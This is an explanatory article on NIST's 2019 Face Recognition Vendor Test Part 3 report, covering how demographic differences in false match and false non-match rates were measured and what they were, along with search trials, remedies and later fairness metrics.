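# NIST's 2019 Evaluation of Demographic Differences in Face Recognition (NISTIR 8280)

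## How NIST tested face recognition across demographic groups

In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a test of 189 face recognition algorithms. It found that most of them had different error rates for people of different sex, age, and race or country of birth. The rate of wrongly matching two different people often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while the rate of failing to match two photos of the same person usually varied by a factor of less than 3.

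*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (NISTIR 8280, 2019), by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, breaks down face recognition errors by demographic group. The Face Recognition Vendor Test is a standing programme in which developers submit algorithms and NIST measures their accuracy. Parts 1 and 2 covered overall performance. The algorithms in Part 3 came from 99 developers, mostly companies but also a few universities. The report was written for policy makers, developers, and the people who buy and run face recognition systems, as both use of the technology and claims that it was biased were growing.

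### Why the Gender Shades studies did not settle the question

Much of that debate relied on two studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The first, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), compared how accurately commercial software estimated gender from photos of people of different skin types and genders. According to Grother and colleagues, two of the algorithms assigned the wrong gender to black women almost 35% of the time. Raji and Buolamwini published the second study in 2019. Commentators widely cited both as evidence that face recognition was biased.

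Grother and colleagues answered that neither study had tested face recognition. A gender classifier assigns one photo to one of a few built-in categories. A face recognition algorithm measures how alike the faces in two photos are. It has no built-in categories or stored information about particular people, and it has usually never processed the people in the photos before. Since a comparison can involve two people, the age, sex and race of both can affect the result. A classifier's error rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often a recognition algorithm will confuse one person with another.

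NIST still learned from the MIT work that a person's demographic group can greatly affect how well face-processing software performs, and that quality varies widely between developers. NIST set out to measure the equivalent effects in face recognition and urged anyone reporting bias to state which kind of algorithm they had tested.

### From two photos to a decision

Face recognition has two main uses. Verification, or one-to-one comparison, checks whether two images show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone or presents a passport. Identification, or one-to-many search, looks for one face in a database of enrolled faces. The steps below are for verification.

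1. A face detector finds the face in each photo.
2. A feature extractor, typically a neural network that the developer has trained on photos labelled by identity, turns each face into a feature vector, a list of numbers that encodes information about identity.
3. A comparator takes the two vectors and produces a similarity score.
4. The system compares the score with a threshold. A score at or above the threshold counts as a match, and a lower score as a non-match.

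Each vendor chooses its own scale for the scores. In one of NIST's tests, the threshold was about 1.38 for an algorithm from Imperial College London and about 37.8 for one from the Chinese company Yitu. Values on different scales can't be compared directly, so NIST compared algorithms by their error rates.

Those rates come from two sets of comparisons. Same-person comparisons pair two photos of one individual; impostor comparisons pair photos of two different people. For a threshold T, the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR) are proportions:

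FMR(T) = impostor comparisons scoring at or above T ÷ all impostor comparisons

FNMR(T) = same-person comparisons scoring below T ÷ all same-person comparisons

To illustrate the trade-off between the two rates, suppose ten same-person comparisons score 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.81, 0.77, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.45, and ten impostor comparisons score 0.70, 0.61, 0.52, 0.44, 0.38, 0.33, 0.27, 0.21, 0.15 and 0.08.

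| Threshold | Impostor scores at or above it | FMR | Same-person scores below it | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70, 0.61, 0.52 | 30% | 0.45 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 0.70, 0.61 | 20% | 0.58, 0.45 | 20% |
| 0.75 | none | 0% | 0.72, 0.66, 0.58, 0.45 | 40% |

Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more legitimate users. At a door or a border gate, a false non-match is usually an inconvenience that a second attempt can fix, while a false match can let the wrong person through. Operators therefore set thresholds that make false matches very rare. Grother and colleagues report that target FMRs typically range from one in a million to one in a hundred.

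Measuring rates that low takes many comparisons. By a statistical rule of thumb, N independent comparisons can support an estimate no lower than about 3/N. A false match rate of 0.00003 (three in 100,000) therefore requires at least 100,000 impostor comparisons in every group, and more in practice because the same photo appears in many pairs. In its main international test, NIST compared 442,019 photos with 441,517 photos of other people, which produced about 195 billion impostor scores for each of 126 verification algorithms. Even for Somali men, a small group in this study, there were more than 1.7 million comparisons between different men.

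Algorithms sometimes cannot extract any features from a photo. NIST gave every verification comparison involving such a photo a score of zero. This rule raises FNMR and lowers FMR, and it prevents developers from improving their results by having their algorithms reject difficult images.

### The photographs and their labels

NIST ran the algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from working databases of the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, according to NIST's announcement of the report. They form four sets, all with records of sex and age.

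| Set | Race or origin label | Image quality | Main use in one-to-one tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| US police mugshots | Race | High, with small variations in pose | Both error rates, by race and sex |
| Immigration applications | Country of birth | High, with controlled lighting and a white background | False matches by country, sex and age |
| Visa applications | Country of birth | High, though many are photos of paper prints | False matches by age, including young children |
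| Border crossings | Country of birth | Lower, because officers work quickly in poor light | False non-matches, against application photos |

Only the mugshots carried race labels, and those labels are coarse. They follow an FBI coding standard reproduced in NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), the annex on the mugshots. The code for "white" includes Mexican, Puerto Rican, Cuban, and Central and South American people "regardless of race". The code for "Asian" includes Chinese, Japanese, Indian and Samoan people. NIST did not know whether people stated their own sex at booking or the officer filled it in.

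For the international comparisons, country of birth stood in for race. The authors chose 24 countries in seven regions:

- Eastern Europe: Poland, Russia and Ukraine
- Central America: El Salvador, Mexico and Nicaragua
- West Africa: Ghana, Liberia and Nigeria
- The Caribbean: Haiti and Jamaica
- East Africa: Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia
- South Asia: India, Iran, Iraq and Pakistan
- East Asia: China, Japan, Korea, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam

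These countries supplied many photos and have seen fairly little long-distance immigration, which makes birthplace a reasonable guide to ancestry. NIST concedes in the annex on the application photos that this guide is less reliable for some countries than others. Mexico has had more immigration than Japan, and Vietnam has at least 50 ethnic groups besides the Kinh majority. The regional groupings are also debatable, since Iran and Iraq could have formed their own group. These problems don't affect the error rates as rates by country of birth, which matter in their own right for border control, but they do limit comparison between the sets. West Africans in application photos and black Americans in mugshots are different populations with different labels, and the "white" mugshot group is broader than the Eastern European one.

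The visa photos came from applicants in more than 100 countries. They include children and infants, according to NIST's annex on the visa photos, whereas the application photos include nobody under 12.

### One threshold for every group

A difference between groups' typical similarity scores has a practical effect only when it pushes more of one group's scores across the threshold. Grother and colleagues call the resulting gap in error rates a demographic differential. To measure these gaps, they set a single threshold for each algorithm within a test and applied it to everyone, because nearly all deployed systems, such as passport gates, work that way.

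Many academic studies had instead adjusted the threshold separately for each group until every group had the same FMR, and then compared the FNMRs. This can misrepresent the errors of a system that uses one threshold for everyone. Suppose the invented scores above belong to group A, and group B has identical same-person scores but impostor scores that are each 0.10 higher. At a shared threshold of 0.60, both groups have an FNMR of 20%, while FMR is 20% in group A and 30% in group B. To hold FMR at 20% in both groups, an analyst would have to raise group B's threshold, say to 0.70, where its FNMR is 30%. The analyst would then report more false non-matches in group B and equal false matches, although a real system set at 0.60 would produce more false matches in group B and equal false non-matches.

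NIST discounted one earlier study partly for this reason. El Khiyari and Wechsler reported in 2016 that two algorithms verified men, older people and white people more accurately. They compared FNMRs at a fixed FMR, which hid any differences in false matches.

For the international test, NIST set a shared threshold for each algorithm using about 93 million impostor comparisons of mugshots. It chose the lowest threshold that kept the false match rate (FMR) at or below 0.00003, then applied that threshold to the application photos. For the comparison by race within the mugshots, it set the threshold so that white men had an FMR of 0.0001. The first procedure assumes that a threshold carries over from one kind of photo to another, which was not true for a few algorithms. Three of them, including one from the Chinese company SenseTime, had high FMRs for almost every pairing of countries. The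 absolute rates for those algorithms are therefore of little use for assessing any group, though NIST could still see the usual pattern of differences between countries.

### How NIST paired impostors

An FMR also depends on which strangers a tester compares. Evaluators had traditionally paired people at random or compared everyone with everyone, so many pairs were people whom almost any algorithm can tell apart, such as a young woman from one continent and an old man from another. Grother and colleagues suspect that this practice came from fingerprint testing, where the patterns that algorithms compare have no clear genetic basis. Faces, however, reflect ancestry, sex and age. Someone trying to pass a border check with a stolen passport would also choose one from a person of the same sex and ethnicity and a similar age.

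NIST therefore sorted impostor pairs by how much the two people had in common. Its example is imperial-002, an algorithm from Imperial College London that was among the more accurate in the test. The broadest average of the false match rate (FMR) covered all 57,600 combinations of the two people's country, age group and sex. The narrowest covered only the 240 combinations in which they shared all three, and intermediate averages covered pairs that shared one or two. The mean FMR grew as the pairs became more alike. In each of the 24 countries, pairs of people of the same country, sex and age group had an FMR more than ten times as high as under random pairing. An earlier study backed by the Department of Homeland Security, using a different commercial algorithm, had found a hundredfold rise when it matched impostors by age, sex and race.

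Pairing people this way raises the measured FMR for everybody, so the tenfold rise is not itself a difference between groups. It shows that a vendor's figure from random pairs can badly understate the risk from a plausible impostor. The pairing also allows a fairer comparison between countries, because it compares men with others of the same country and age group, such as Polish men with Polish men and Vietnamese men with Vietnamese men.

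### What the study left out

NIST ran the algorithms as the developers submitted them. It did not retrain them on its own photos or invite developers to reduce the differences before the test. The submissions were prototypes and not always products on sale, so a result for a company's algorithm may not hold for the system that a police force or an airport later buys from that company. NIST advised system owners to test the algorithm they run, using the images they collect. It did not average results across algorithms, which it compared to taking the mean temperature of Montreal and Miami, because an operation normally runs only one algorithm.

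NIST did not explain the differences it measured. It did not relate errors to skin tone or any other visible feature, partly because measuring skin tone across millions of photos would require another algorithm, which might have its own demographic differences. It also did not build a statistical model to separate the influence of race from that of contrast, brightness or other image properties. It had no data on how people interacted with the cameras, so it could not report how often a system failed to capture a usable photo.

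The four sets also contained no images from the internet or from video surveillance. Darrell West had already objected in *10 actions that will protect people from facial recognition software* (Brookings Institution, October 2019) that NIST's tests on standards-compliant images "don't translate to everyday scenarios". Grother and colleagues replied that false matches were elevated for some groups even in high-quality images, that the border crossing set contained poorer photos, and that some agencies had worked for years to bring their real photographs up to portrait standard. The FBI, for example, had promoted standards for mugshots since the 1990s.

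The first part of that reply is a strong argument that bad photography does not explain the differences in false matches. The application photos had even lighting, plain backgrounds and little or no blur, yet the differences still appeared. Consistent with this, a later NIST presentation (2021) attributed most false matches to biological similarity between two faces, which occurs in good images too. West's objection still applies to street cameras and social media pictures, because the authors acknowledged that their results do not capture any differences that may exist there.

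## Which groups had more errors in one-to-one comparison

In NIST's main international test, which ran 126 verification algorithms on the application photos, most algorithms had their lowest false match rates (FMRs) for people born in Eastern Europe and their highest for people born in East Africa, West Africa or East Asia. Rates for South Asians and Central Americans were also raised, though slightly less.

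### False matches by country of birth

Grother and colleagues use imperial-002, the Imperial College London algorithm, as an example. When it compared strangers of the same sex and country but of any age, its FMR was 0.000046 for Polish faces and 0.0024 for Vietnamese faces, about fifty times higher.

The next table covers only people aged 35 to 50, the largest age group. It shows NIST's rates converted to false matches per 100,000 comparisons between strangers of the same sex and from the same country. The last column is for yitu-003, a Chinese algorithm that was one of the most accurate in the test. NIST's target for both algorithms was 3 per 100,000.

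| Country of birth | imperial-002, men | imperial-002, women | yitu-003, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 3.4 | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| India | 26 | 76 | 4.5 |
| Nigeria | 47 | 120 | 11 |
| Mexico | 71 | 110 | 37 |
| China | 100 | 280 | 3.0 |
| Vietnam | 150 | 540 | 11 |
| Somalia | 680 | 4,900 | 250 |

Almost every algorithm had its highest FMR for Somali faces, and NIST first suspected bad data. If officials had filed one person under two names, for example, a correct match would look like a false one. But Somali faces also matched Ethiopian faces unusually often, and the same person is unlikely to have been filed under both nationalities. The average similarity score between different Somali people was also very high, so a few unusual pairs could not explain the result. Most of the Somali women wore a headdress that covered their hair and ears, which may have added to their false matches, but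 this can't explain the rate for Somali men, who almost never wore head coverings.

False match rates (FMRs) were also high between people from some different countries. Among Ghana, Liberia and Nigeria, which share no borders, strangers from different countries were falsely matched about as often as strangers from the same country. FMRs were raised when West African faces were compared with Caribbean or Kenyan faces, but not with Ethiopian or Somali ones. In East Asia, many algorithms had somewhat lower FMRs between northern and southern countries, such as Korea and Vietnam, than within the north or the south. These patterns follow ancestry more closely than nationality, so local differences in passport photography are unlikely to explain them.

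### False matches by race in US mugshots

NIST ran 3 million mugshot comparisons for each of eight groups defined by race and sex. The baseline is white men, whose FMR was fixed at 0.0001. The rates for imperial-002 are below, with approximate multiples of the white male rate in brackets.

| Race label | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian | 0.0068 (68) | 0.0047 (47) |
| Asian | 0.0013 (13) | 0.0005 (5) |
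| Black | 0.001 (10) | 0.00025 (2.5) |
| White | 0.0002 (2) | 0.0001 (1) |

American Indians, a label that includes Alaska Natives, had the highest false match rates with most algorithms. NIST could not explain why, but it thought duplicate identities in the police records were an unlikely cause because fingerprints backed up those identities. Whether Asian or black people had the higher rate depended on their sex and the algorithm.

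Black men had a much smaller increase in the mugshots than West African men had in the application photos, where imperial-002's rates were 13 to 18 times the Polish rate. The two tests used different populations and baselines, and the mugshot pairs were not matched by age, so the figures aren't interchangeable, and a multiple quoted from NIST's report is unclear unless the test is named.

Earlier, much smaller studies had found differences in the same direction. Grother and colleagues report that Cavazos and co-workers at the University of Texas at Dallas found false match rates roughly ten times higher for Asian than for white university volunteers. A team at the Florida Institute of Technology found a similar gap between African Americans and white people in mugshots.

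### Sex and age

Women's FMRs were usually 2 to 5 times as high as men's. The ratio depended on the algorithm, the country and the age group, and it was smaller in mugshots than in application photos. With the imperial-002 algorithm, it was about 2 for Poles aged 35 to 50 and about 7 for Somalis. The effect of sex was generally smaller than that of race or birthplace.

False matches were also more common at both ends of the age range. In the application photos, women over 65 had the highest FMR in almost every country, and men over 65 often did too. For Polish women, imperial-002's rate rose from about 0.00008 at ages 35 to 50 to about 0.001 over 65. For Somali women, it rose from about 0.05 to about 0.17, so roughly one in six comparisons between different Somali women over 65 produced a match. Rates were also higher for people aged 12 to 20, especially men.

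For younger children, NIST used the visa photos. It compared people of the same sex and region, with imperial-002's threshold set to give an FMR of 0.0001 across all pairs of different people. Pairs of different children aged four or under falsely matched at a rate of about 0.025. The rate was about 0.001 for adults in their late twenties and about 0.01 for people over 72. These figures are averages over many countries, so they don't show any variation by birthplace.

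Comparisons between a male and a female face usually had very low false match rates. Among the youngest and oldest people, however, the rates for these comparisons were well above the target.

### What "100 times" compares

One of the comparisons behind the "100 times" figure combines the effect of sex with that of birthplace. For a cluster of algorithms, the FMR was about 0.003 for West African women, which is 100 times the white male target of 0.00003. The same algorithms had an FMR of about 0.00012 for Eastern European women, which is about 4 times the target. The rate for West African women was therefore about 25 times the rate for Eastern European women.

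So 25 is the better estimate of the difference associated with birthplace for these algorithms. But the larger figure doesn't always depend on comparing women with men. Rates within East Africa were often about 100 times those within Eastern Europe, and with imperial-002, the rate for Somali men aged 35 to 50 was about 200 times that for Polish men of the same age.

Grother and colleagues compare a hundredfold increase to replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one. A thief with one guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance against four digits and a 1 in 100 chance against two. The analogy illustrates the ratio, not the actual odds. With imperial-002, a man using the passport of another man of similar age would pass about once in 30,000 tries if both were Polish and about once in 150 if both were Somali.

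### Why false match rates might differ

NIST measured these differences without explaining them, but some of its results are relevant to the cause. Most importantly, several algorithms developed in China did not have the usual increase in false match rate for East Asian faces, so the increase is not inevitable. In the table of countries, for example, yitu-003 had a slightly lower FMR for Chinese men than for Polish men. Algorithms from Megvii, Hikvision, Dahua and a few other Chinese developers also had much lower rates for East Asians than most algorithms did.

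A natural explanation is that Chinese developers trained their algorithms on more Chinese faces. Yitu said at a meeting in London in 2017 that its training data included around a billion photographs of Chinese nationals, although NIST did not know whether that was all of its data. However, a developer's location is only a rough guide to its data. SenseTime and Deepglint are also Chinese, but they submitted algorithms with the usual East Asian increase. The few algorithms from developers in India and Bangladesh also did not bring the South Asian rate down to the target.

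Yitu-003 also had a smaller increase for West Africans, which Chinese training photos do not obviously explain. Its FMRs for men from Ghana, Liberia and Nigeria were still 3 to 6 times the Polish rate, and its FMR for Somali men was nearly 80 times the Polish rate. Grother and colleagues took the smaller increase as proof that an algorithm can avoid higher FMRs in West Africans, but their figures support only the more modest conclusion that this algorithm greatly reduced the differences.

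Later experiments have tested the role of training data more directly. For *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues trained models on 1.3 million photos with balanced numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. Balancing the data did not by itself produce the fairest model, and they note that it can lower overall accuracy.

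Linghu and colleagues' explanation is that balanced training can bring the groups' average impostor scores closer together without closing the gaps between their highest scores, which come from the strangers who look most alike. The FMR depends on those highest scores at the high thresholds that operators use. They therefore changed the training to push apart the most similar strangers within each ethnic group. This generally reduced the gaps in error rates compared with ordinary training, which is good evidence that how developers train a model matters as well as the mix of faces in the training data.

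Equal numbers may also be a poor measure of balance. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that some photos of people in a group help a model tell that group's members apart more than other photos do. For instance, a thousand near-identical portraits could teach a model less than a smaller, more varied set.

Other research examines how models arrange faces. Each feature vector is in effect a point in a mathematical space where similar faces are close together. *DenseFace* (2026) found that non-Caucasian and female faces were in more crowded parts of that space than the faces of Caucasian men. If a system counts any two faces within a fixed distance as a match, people in crowded areas will have more false matches. This fits NIST's results by race and sex, but it leaves the cause of the crowding unexplained.

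Blurry photographs do not seem to be the main cause either. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) tested small models on faces at several resolutions, using one threshold per model for all groups. Caucasian faces always had the lowest FMR and African faces the highest, and training on low-resolution images did not consistently narrow the gap. This agrees with the differences NIST found in good portraits.

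These studies used research models, mostly trained on public photo collections, rather than the commercial algorithms that NIST tested in 2019. They make it likely that training contributed to the 2019 differences, but they can't show how much of any company's result came from its data, its training method or real similarity between faces.

### False non-matches and image quality

Differences in the false non-match rate (FNMR) were much smaller, usually below a factor of 3, and depended more on the algorithm. When algorithms compared application photos with border crossing photos, FNMR ranged from about 0.1% to more than 10% depending on the algorithm. Within one of the more accurate algorithms, it typically varied by a factor of two or three between countries. The choice of algorithm could therefore affect a traveller's chance of being wrongly rejected more than their country of birth.

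With the 52 most accurate algorithms, FNMRs in the mugshots were lowest for black people and highest for Asian people and American Indians. Most of these algorithms missed fewer than 1% of same-person pairs. NIST warned that the pattern might not be due to race. People's faces change over time, and the gap between a person's two mugshots may have been longer in some groups than in others.

The order was different in the border photos, where people born in Africa and the Caribbean had the highest FNMRs, followed by Eastern Europeans. But the best algorithms made few of these errors. VisionLabs' visionlabs-007 had an FNMR below 1% for nearly every group, and its highest rates, for Liberian and Somali women under 45, were below 1.4%.

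Photography probably explains much of the change. Police mugshot standards address both dark and light skin. At the border, bright light behind a traveller often left dark skin underexposed. NIST staff saw this when they looked through the images, but did not measure brightness or test its effect on the scores. They also suggested that height might matter, because a camera pointed up at a tall person can catch strong ceiling lights. Underexposed dark skin would not explain the raised rates for Eastern Europeans, so other factors must have contributed.

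In an experiment that supports the link, *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) found that controlling the brightness of facial skin narrowed the gap between two demographic groups' scores by about 30% to 58%. One method used only pairs of photos in which the face was almost equally bright. Scores within each group also improved, which reduced false non-matches. NIST's current page on the subject, *FRTE Demographics*, likewise warns that poor photography, such as inadequate light, can create a demographic effect in false negatives.

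Good photographs reduced both false non-matches and the gaps between groups. When NIST compared one application photo with another, these errors were so rare that it struggled to measure any gap.

Women had higher FNMRs than men in most cases, though around 98% of comparisons for women still succeeded. In the border photos, however, men had the higher rate in Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica, and among people aged 45 or over in Haiti and Ghana. *Frequency Matters* (2025) reviews several proposed causes of the gap between the sexes, including hairstyles that hide part of the face and differences in facial hair. The time between photos may also contribute. Grother and colleagues cite a laboratory study of 525 volunteers in which women's same-person scores were lower than men's when the photos were taken up to four years apart.

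Training data can affect false non-matches too. *SynthFaces* (2026) compared models trained on two sets of computer-generated faces, one of them demographically balanced. On five standard tests, the largest ratio between racial groups' false non-match rates averaged 1.10 with the balanced set and 1.53 with the other. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates. Models trained on the balanced set were also less accurate overall. The two sets differed in other ways besides balance, so the comparison does not show how much of the effect came from balance alone.

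### Both errors at one threshold

A group can have a higher rate of one error and a lower rate of the other. The table below gives imperial-002's results for mugshots at a single threshold, which is stricter than the one in the earlier mugshot table. Impostor comparisons paired people of the same sex and race. NIST did not show FMRs below 0.00001.

| Group | FNMR | FMR |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian women | 1.70% | 0.0005 |
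| Asian women | 1.43% | 0.00004 |
| Black women | 0.36% | 0.000025 |
| White women | 0.77% | 0.00001 or lower |
| American Indian men | 1.21% | 0.00025 |
| Asian men | 0.51% | 0.000016 |
| Black men | 0.21% | 0.00001 or lower |
| White men | 0.62% | 0.00001 or lower |

The algorithm failed to recognise black women less than half as often as it did white women, but it confused two different black women at least 2.5 times as often as two different white women. Whether it was "less accurate" for black women therefore depends on which error is counted. If it were used to unlock phones, black women would have had fewer failed attempts but weaker protection against a stranger.

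An algorithm that gave one group higher similarity scores overall would produce more false positives and fewer false negatives for that group, because more impostors and more same-person pairs would pass the threshold. American Indian women had the highest rates of both errors, so changing their threshold could lower one rate only by raising the other.

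## Database searches and NIST's later measurements

A phone compares a face with one enrolled person, while a police force or border agency may compare it with millions of people in a gallery (a database of enrolled faces). NIST uses two error rates for these searches. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return a candidate at or above the threshold. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person.

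### How a small error rate grows in a search

Most identification algorithms compare the search photo with every face in the gallery and then sort the scores. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a note from 2022, explains how the false match rate (FMR) affects such a search. If the gallery holds N people and the comparisons are independent, a search for someone who isn't enrolled avoids a false positive only when all N scores fall below the threshold. The probability of that is (1 − FMR)^N, so:

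FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

The table applies the formula to two groups whose FMRs differ by a factor of ten. It counts only enrolled people from the searched person's own group, where most false matches occur.

| Enrolled people from the group | FPIR if FMR is 0.00003 | FPIR if FMR is 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 95% |

When the rates are low, FPIR is roughly N times FMR, so the tenfold difference in FMR between the two groups produces a nearly tenfold difference in FPIR. In the last row, the ratio falls below four only because searches for the second group nearly always return a false positive.

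According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), some readers of the 2019 report asked why anyone should care about FMRs as small as 1 in 10,000. Such rates matter in a search because the algorithm has to reject every stranger in the gallery, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. NIST gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats. Even with an FMR of one in a million, the casino should expect about five false alarms a day.

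The make-up of the gallery also matters. In another of NIST's examples, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The FMR is 0.00001 between women, 0.0000001 between men and zero between the sexes, which gives an FPIR of about 18% for women and 0.8% for men. If the operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who aren't enrolled, women will account for about 96% of the false positives, although a fifth of the people in the gallery are women.

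The number of false positives also depends on whom the operator searches for, which a test of the algorithm alone can't measure. If police search for one group twice as often as another, that group will have twice as many false positives even when the algorithm has the same FPIR for both.

### Where the formula fails

A significant minority of identification algorithms don't simply run N separate comparisons. Some adjust each score in light of the other scores from the same search. Others arrange the gallery into an index or graph in advance, so a search examines only part of it. In both cases the score for two photos can depend on who else is in the gallery, and the formula no longer applies.

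Some of these algorithms also stabilise the highest impostor scores, so that FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. NIST says this reduces differences between groups. A plausible reason is that a face from a group with high FMRs will resemble many enrolled strangers at once. An algorithm that processes all those high scores together can discount them, which a one-to-one algorithm can't do because it compares only one pair of faces. NIST therefore recommends measuring demographic differences in searches directly.

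### The 2019 search trials

Grother and colleagues ran three search trials, all with mugshots of people aged 20 to 40. Each gallery had equal numbers from two groups:

- 800,000 white men and 800,000 white women
- 500,000 black men and 500,000 black women
- 800,000 black men and 800,000 white men

For people in the gallery, the search photo came from a different calendar year and was at most five years newer than the enrolled one. NIST also ran searches with photos of people who weren't in the gallery, using equal numbers from each group.

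The clearest difference was in false positives for black women. At the same threshold, many algorithms had an FPIR about ten times as high for black women as for black men. The gallery held as many men as women, so its make-up can't explain the difference.

Differences in FNIR were smaller. Black men usually had a lower FNIR than white men, often by well under a factor of two, though algorithms from seven developers, including Idemia and Aware, were exceptions. Women generally had a higher FNIR than men of the same race. However, when NIST ignored the threshold and looked only at the top of the candidate list, the right person appeared there more often for white women than for men. This was less true of black women, and NISTIR 8280 suggests that high-scoring strangers may have ranked above the right woman.

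Demographic differences in one-to-one comparison therefore usually persisted in searches, but Grother and colleagues could detect no false positive differences in some identification algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia. They also singled out NEC-3, from the Japanese company NEC, as on many measures the most accurate algorithm they had tested. Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks also supplied algorithms with stable false positive rates. In its announcement of the report, NIST said that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate.

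Idemia had publicly described how it achieved this, according to Grother and colleagues. Its algorithm and the others in this group kept FPIR roughly constant whatever the gallery size, which NIST's 2022 note attributes to stabilising the highest impostor scores. But the 2019 finding of "undetectable" differences came from three trials that covered only black and white Americans aged 20 to 40. The trials did not include older people or American Indians, who had the highest FMRs in the one-to-one mugshot test.

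### Searches that always return candidates

Police investigators have traditionally used identification without a threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, however low their scores, and a person reviews them. If the person in the photo isn't in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, so FPIR is 100% for every group. Grother and colleagues therefore called differences in the algorithm's false positives "immaterial" in such searches. The outcome depends on how well the reviewer rejects the wrong candidates. They cite evidence that people often do this poorly, and that accuracy depends on the demographic groups of both the reviewer and the faces.

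The argument is correct about the number of false candidates, but it leaves out how convincing they are. If strangers in one group tend to have higher similarity scores, the false candidates for that group may look more like the person in the photo and be harder to reject. NIST did not test this, because human review was outside the study.

Some investigators do search with a threshold. In *Face Recognition*, a June talk, Grother (2026) described a Clearview AI search that first applies a high threshold. If it returns nothing, the investigator can lower the threshold and try again. Differences in FPIR matter here because they affect who appears as a lead at each step.

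### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy for false positives is a higher threshold. NIST's 2025 guide advises operators to set it for the group with the highest FPIR, which keeps every other group at or below the target. A higher threshold also causes more missed matches for everyone. For one algorithm in the 2019 trials, lowering FPIR to 0.0001 raised FNIR to 50%, so half of the searches for enrolled people failed. Grother and colleagues considered but rejected giving each person their own threshold.

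They also recommended research into more diverse training data and better training methods. Later experiments support better training methods more clearly than more diverse data, since balanced data alone did not reliably close the gaps.

Another proposal is to find facial features that can tell twins apart. Twins are a practical problem in large galleries because, according to Grother, about 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins and 2.4% are fraternal twins. Features fine enough to distinguish twins might also distinguish strangers who look alike, which would help most in the groups with high FMRs.

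Adding an iris scan could help for a different reason. According to NIST's 2022 note, experts widely consider false match rates for irises and fingerprints to be independent of demographic group. Two women of similar age and ancestry may have similar faces, but this does not make their irises more alike. But the operator needs suitable iris images of everyone, which a police force with only a photo of a suspect won't have.

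Better photography mainly reduces false negatives. Grother and colleagues suggested automatic checks of image quality, cameras that detect and adjust to the face, and closer adherence to photographic standards. Sirotin (2021) reported that demographic and related traits affected same-person scores in at least 43% of 148 commercial systems. Taller people scored lower, probably because of the camera's height, and people whose faces appeared lighter scored higher. An operator can correct much of this with better lighting and an adjustable camera.

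### Summarising the differences in one number

Buyers can't easily compare algorithms when each has dozens of error rates. By 2021 NIST was experimenting with an "Inequity Measure" based on ratios, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans for further biometrics bias evaluation unveiled in EAB webinar*. In July 2022 NIST published a draft report, *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (NISTIR 8429). Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that demographic differences had shrunk as developers worked on them, but that the size of the improvement was hard to measure.

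NIST later renamed the Face Recognition Vendor Test the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Its public table of one-to-one results includes several summary measures, three of which compare the highest group FMR with the rates of other groups. One divides it by the lowest group FMR, another by the arithmetic mean of all groups' FMRs, and the third by their geometric mean, which for n groups is the nth root of the product of their FMRs.

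Suppose algorithm A has FMRs of 0.00001, 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003 in four groups. Their arithmetic mean is 0.00011 and their geometric mean is about 0.000055. Algorithm B has FMRs of 0.000005, 0.0002, 0.0002 and 0.0003.

| Measure | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst ÷ best | 30 | 60 |
| Worst ÷ arithmetic mean | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Worst ÷ geometric mean | 5.5 | 3.4 |

B is twice as unequal as A on the first measure but more equal on the other two. It does better on those partly because its two middle groups have higher error rates than A's, which raises the average. None of the three measures shows how common errors are overall, because the ratios would stay the same if every rate were 100 times higher.

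The table also gives the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all groups have the same rate and rises towards 1 as the rates become more unequal. An international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, requires both the Gini coefficient and the ratio of the worst rate to the geometric mean. The ratio can't be calculated if any group has no errors, because the geometric mean is then zero. Howard (2022) listed this problem as an open question.

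A vendor's claim to be the fairest therefore means little unless it names the measure and the competitors. In 2022 Idemia said that one of its one-to-one algorithms was more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate competing algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. In the example above, A would be "twice as fair" as B on one measure, but B would be fairer on the other two. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security described its latest search algorithm as "Top Tier in Fairness" for FPIR, using its own label rather than one of NIST's measures.

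### Differences in newer algorithms

NIST last updated its one-to-one table in March 2025. The table covers 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes, with each algorithm's threshold set to give an overall FMR of 0.00003.

Some newer algorithms still have differences as large as those of 2019. In June 2026 Grother presented results for an algorithm that Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. Its FMR was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, roughly 220 times higher.

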